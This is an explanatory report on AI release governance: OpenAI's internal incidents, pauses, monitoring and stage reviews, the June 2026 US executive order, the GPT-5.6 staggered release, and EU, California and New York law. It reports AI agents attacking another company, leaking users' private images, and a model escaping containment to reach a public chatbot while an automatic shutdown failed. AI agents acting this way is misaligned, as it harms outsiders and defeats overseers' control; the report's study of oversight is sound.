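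Warning signs preceded the attack. In May, agents in the same research systems began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July their activity led to an outage. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Its public products therefore had better safeguards than its own research, although staged release normally treats internal use as the safest stage.

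OpenAI's rules partly caused this gap. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The first such model was Astra, which was not involved in the attack. A model below that level can still break into another company if thousands of copies run with their safeguards off.

Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of incidents besides this attack, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some of the incidents, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet.

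### Two pauses in three months

OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and, later that month, paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and reported that the company had isolated risky research more strictly from the internet and its other systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at Sol's level or above.

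OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 28 August, with new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back.

About three weeks later, on 20 September, another model escaped containment. While working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the failed shutdown.

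OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn took the escape as a sign that the August measures were insufficient, and they clearly failed to keep a model off the internet. But they produced an alert quickly, and the known consequences were much smaller than in July. This may not have been the only lapse, since the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

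### Reviews before each stage

Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI has since tried to move the decision earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document its safety measures in a structured way before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the developer would produce a full safety case, though OpenAI admitted that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

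OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The priority during research is containment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to test the barriers continually. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff can use it, then monitors the model closely. Protection against misuse becomes a major concern at the last stage, when outsiders get access.

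Under this arrangement, giving a model to staff counts as a release and needs its own justification. That improves on rules that apply mainly at launch, but each review must rely on evidence from a stage with narrower access than the one it would permit. Anthropic's 24-hour review had the same weakness, and the worst behaviour was discovered only because monitoring continued afterwards.

OpenAI also needs to be able to act on what its monitoring finds. It now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system had been available in September and staff had given the order as soon as the alert arrived, the model would have run for about 16 minutes after its escape instead of nearly three hours. Even 16 minutes may be too long if an agent can post information publicly.

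## Who should decide when a model is released, and to whom?

Until 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release their models. In June of that year, the US government intervened twice in two weeks. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a short list of customers at first. Besides developers, independent evaluators or the government could make these decisions, and the government could act through voluntary agreements or by law.

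### Leaving it to the developer

The developer knows its model best because its staff have the weights, training records and test results, and it can act fastest because they can stop a launch on the day they find a problem. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) say that letting developers classify their own systems is fast, but object that nobody independent verifies the result.

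The main objection to letting the developer decide is that it profits from a launch while much of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a month early would earn a company $40 million but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost is $10 million, so the early launch is profitable for it. But unless customers gain at least $60 million from the extra month, the expected damage is greater than the total benefit.

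Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed models at some disadvantage to themselves, so commercial pressure does not always determine when a model is released. But a system that relies on the developer's judgement also has to work when the least careful developer is making the decision.

### Letting outsiders look, or letting them decide

Independent evaluators have less to gain from a launch than developers do. They can also run the same tests on several companies' unreleased models, which no developer can do with its rivals' models. The idea of giving outsiders a formal role goes back at least to a 2021 proposal for a staged release board. Such a board could judge whether a developer had learnt enough from one stage to begin the next, so that the developer could not cut a trial short just because a competitor had launched something.

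Toh and Jain also favour an independent body, but theirs would mainly decide who gets access. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Almost anyone could use systems meant for learning. Systems for research and business would require more registration and identity checks as their abilities grew, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A developer would declare what its system was for and submit evidence of its safety, and the body would assign a tier and audit the declaration and the evidence. A developer could not get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational, because its abilities and autonomy could still put it in a higher one.

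Under these proposals, a developer could ignore any decision it disliked unless the law required it to obey the independent body. If developers pay for the body, they may also prefer lenient members.

So far, developers have given some evaluators more access but no power over releases. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. The comparison makes METR sound more powerful than it is, because bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

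Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, METR published its first assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its conclusion, and it also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for understating the acceleration. Readers therefore got an independent conclusion that was unwelcome to Anthropic, but they could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

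OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay before a launch could matter a great deal, because customers and officials cannot act on a warning that appears after the model is out.

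### From testing agreements to an executive order

The US government first asked developers for access to their models. The AI Safety Institute, created under a 2023 order by President Biden, made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release.

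This approach lets the government build expertise without waiting for a law, and companies can share secrets with it that they would not publish. But the centre's position was insecure. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced one who had reportedly been pushed out after four days. In June, just as concern about Mythos was growing, a government directive reined in the centre, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

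Officials had also begun to influence who could use a model. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, the White House opposed its plan to add another 70. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes this opposition to concerns about national security and doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason is awkward because the government was itself a customer and so had an interest in keeping other customers out.

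On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that was meant to formalize such dealings. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs in the United States, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order's text rules this out.

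### What the order says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its hacking ability exceeds a threshold set in the classified process. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

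Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

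News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had access for two weeks before the public, general release would come after about six weeks.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often ignored its users' instructions, would not be covered by the order's early-access process unless it was also good enough at hacking. CAISI can still test for such dangers under its separate agreements.

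The order also protects companies less than it may seem to. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other approval for releasing a model. But it does not restrict the government's existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

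Lawyers immediately questioned how voluntary the order would be in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the substantial institutions it creates, and its subtitle refers to "mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight, and advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

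### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready before the framework was. The company had been showing the government what the model could do since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Techopedia goes further, writing that Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

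Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati first reported the request in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

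OpenAI complied and, on 26 June, opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol was the strongest, to roughly 20 partners. Techopedia cited an internal memo describing a plan to approve access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. The list was due to grow the following week.

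OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. The company said it was acting at the government's request but did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it thought this was the strongest path to wider release within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the episode as the product of an interim period, when the government had announced a review process but had not yet worked out the details.

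On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6 publicly. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

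The official was right about the executive order, which required no permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government use another law against its closest competitor, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional. Quartz (2026) concluded that the government-curated list went beyond the voluntary system in the June order. If the process was voluntary, nobody was clearly responsible for the delay, because the government could truthfully say that the company had made the decision and the company could blame the government.

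### What were the two weeks used for?

During the preview, CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Quartz reports that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross all took part. OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks.

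OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal work. During the preview, the system could pause an answer about security or biology while a larger model reviewed the conversation, which might delay or block legitimate requests. Twenty partners could reveal that a filter often interrupted ordinary coding, but they would be much less useful for finding problems that affect one customer in a thousand.

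Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from the day of general release, states that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because this figure does not compare Sol with the preview version, it does not measure what the delay achieved. When the preview started, OpenAI had already described its safeguards as the strongest it had built.

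The two weeks could plausibly have improved the model's safety, since reviewers with access to secret intelligence may know about attackers' methods that OpenAI does not. But without a list of the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a serious flaw or only asked for reassurance. The delay probably did little harm, because it was short and Altman had hoped from the start for a wider release a couple of weeks after the preview. Still, if every model is to go through this process, there should be evidence that it helps.

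The review also covered only part of the danger. Controlling which customers could use Sol would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the model for research. Someone also has to oversee what a developer does with a model before and after the release decision, no matter who makes it.

### Rules that only participants can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* adds that the official gave no details of its contents. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to discuss it.

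The administration decided to show the framework only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and that it was unclear who could become a trusted partner or whether allied governments would qualify. More than a month later, the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

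There are good reasons to keep the cyber test itself secret, since developers cannot train a model to pass questions they have never seen, and attackers might learn what to try from a detailed public test. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because a company could know how long the government may take, which officials decide, what reasons they must give and how to challenge a decision without learning any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

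Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. A startup that does not know the rules cannot plan its launch around them. If officials treat two companies differently, the one that loses out cannot easily prove it. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan made the same complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, which had no published criteria or appeal process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system "a backdoor licensing regime".

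高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that advisers told the companies the framework's voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This gap spares small developers and universities a burden, but testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind an API, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

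Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the arrangement as a system of soft compliance. In her view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and the basis of the action against Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace changing instructions with public rules.

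Instead, the administration made another voluntary agreement, which Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

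The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The accord could still improve on self-assessment, since an auditor may find controls that a developer has documented but not put into practice. But the developer hires the auditor and still makes the release decision.

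### What the law requires before release

Laws can bind companies that would never sign an accord, and they usually give companies a way to challenge a decision. Since everyone must follow the same rules, a careful developer has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by skipping tests. The laws that now apply to frontier models mostly require developers to assess risks and publish information. None of the three main ones requires government approval before release.

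| Rule | Before release | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documentation | Demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Receive incident reports and seek fines, but not block a release under this law |
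| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish safety protocols and follow them | Receive incident reports and seek fines, but not block a release under this law |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Test covered models and help choose early users if the developer agrees |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission became able to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

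The Commission could therefore stop a release in Europe, but it would normally act once a model was on the market. Acting after release avoids delaying every launch because a few are dangerous, but it helps less when most of the harm could happen in the first few days or when the developer has already published the weights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

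California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

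New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Disclosure laws let outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. But a company that publishes a framework with low standards and follows it may comply with the law and still release a dangerous model. The original New York bill avoided this problem, but under it a court might have had to decide, years after a release, what counted as an unreasonable risk.

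Toh and Jain describe legal thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. A developer can easily count the calculations used in training, and can do so in advance. But a newer model may be more capable than an older one that took more computing power to train, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. Legislators can let a regulator update the threshold, provided the regulator has staff who understand the models.

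The companies disagree about what a federal law should do. According to 高, OpenAI wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. It would like large states to pass similar laws first, so that Congress could adopt what they have in common. Anthropic favours compulsory tests and giving the government power to block dangerous releases, and it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google proposes an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Each company would be subject to the rules it proposes, so legislators should treat them as experts with a stake in the outcome.

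### Dividing the decision

No single body combines the developer's speed and knowledge with an outsider's independence, so one option is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose that a developer, an evaluator and a regulator each wrongly approve 30% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent and all three had to approve a release, only about 3% of dangerous models would get through, but about 27% of safe ones would be blocked. In practice, all three would rely partly on the developer's own tests, so their mistakes would overlap and more than 3% of dangerous models would get through.

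It makes more sense to give each body the task it does best. The developer should decide when a model is ready to be considered for release, and should have to show that it is safe enough. Evaluators should be able to test the final version and publish their conclusion before the launch, even if some of their evidence has to stay confidential. When a developer redacts that evidence, a regulator with security clearance could read the full report, so that the company is not the only one that knows what was withheld from the public.

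The power to stop a launch should belong to the government, because it can override a company and voters can hold it responsible. The law should grant this power and limit how long each delay can last. For instance, officials could delay a model for 30 days if they gave the developer written reasons, but would need a court's approval to extend the delay. A review can be too long or too short to be useful. If major models arrive every two months, a three-month review will always be out of date, while a two-day review may only repeat the developer's own conclusions.

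A law of this kind would not suit every release. Most new models are modest improvements on models already in public use, and reviewing them all would waste the time of the few people qualified to do it. The government could use its power only for models that cross a published threshold or have abilities no available model has. The law should cover biology and the model's own conduct as well as hacking, and apply to open-weight models too.

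The choice of early users needs separate rules because it gives some organisations an advantage. Under the June order, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. A developer may prefer its best customers, while officials may prefer companies that support the administration or agencies that want the computing power. Publishing the selection criteria and the list of accepted organisations, and allowing independent appeals, would make both kinds of favouritism harder. Some defenders may need to keep their access confidential, but the appeal body could still see their names.
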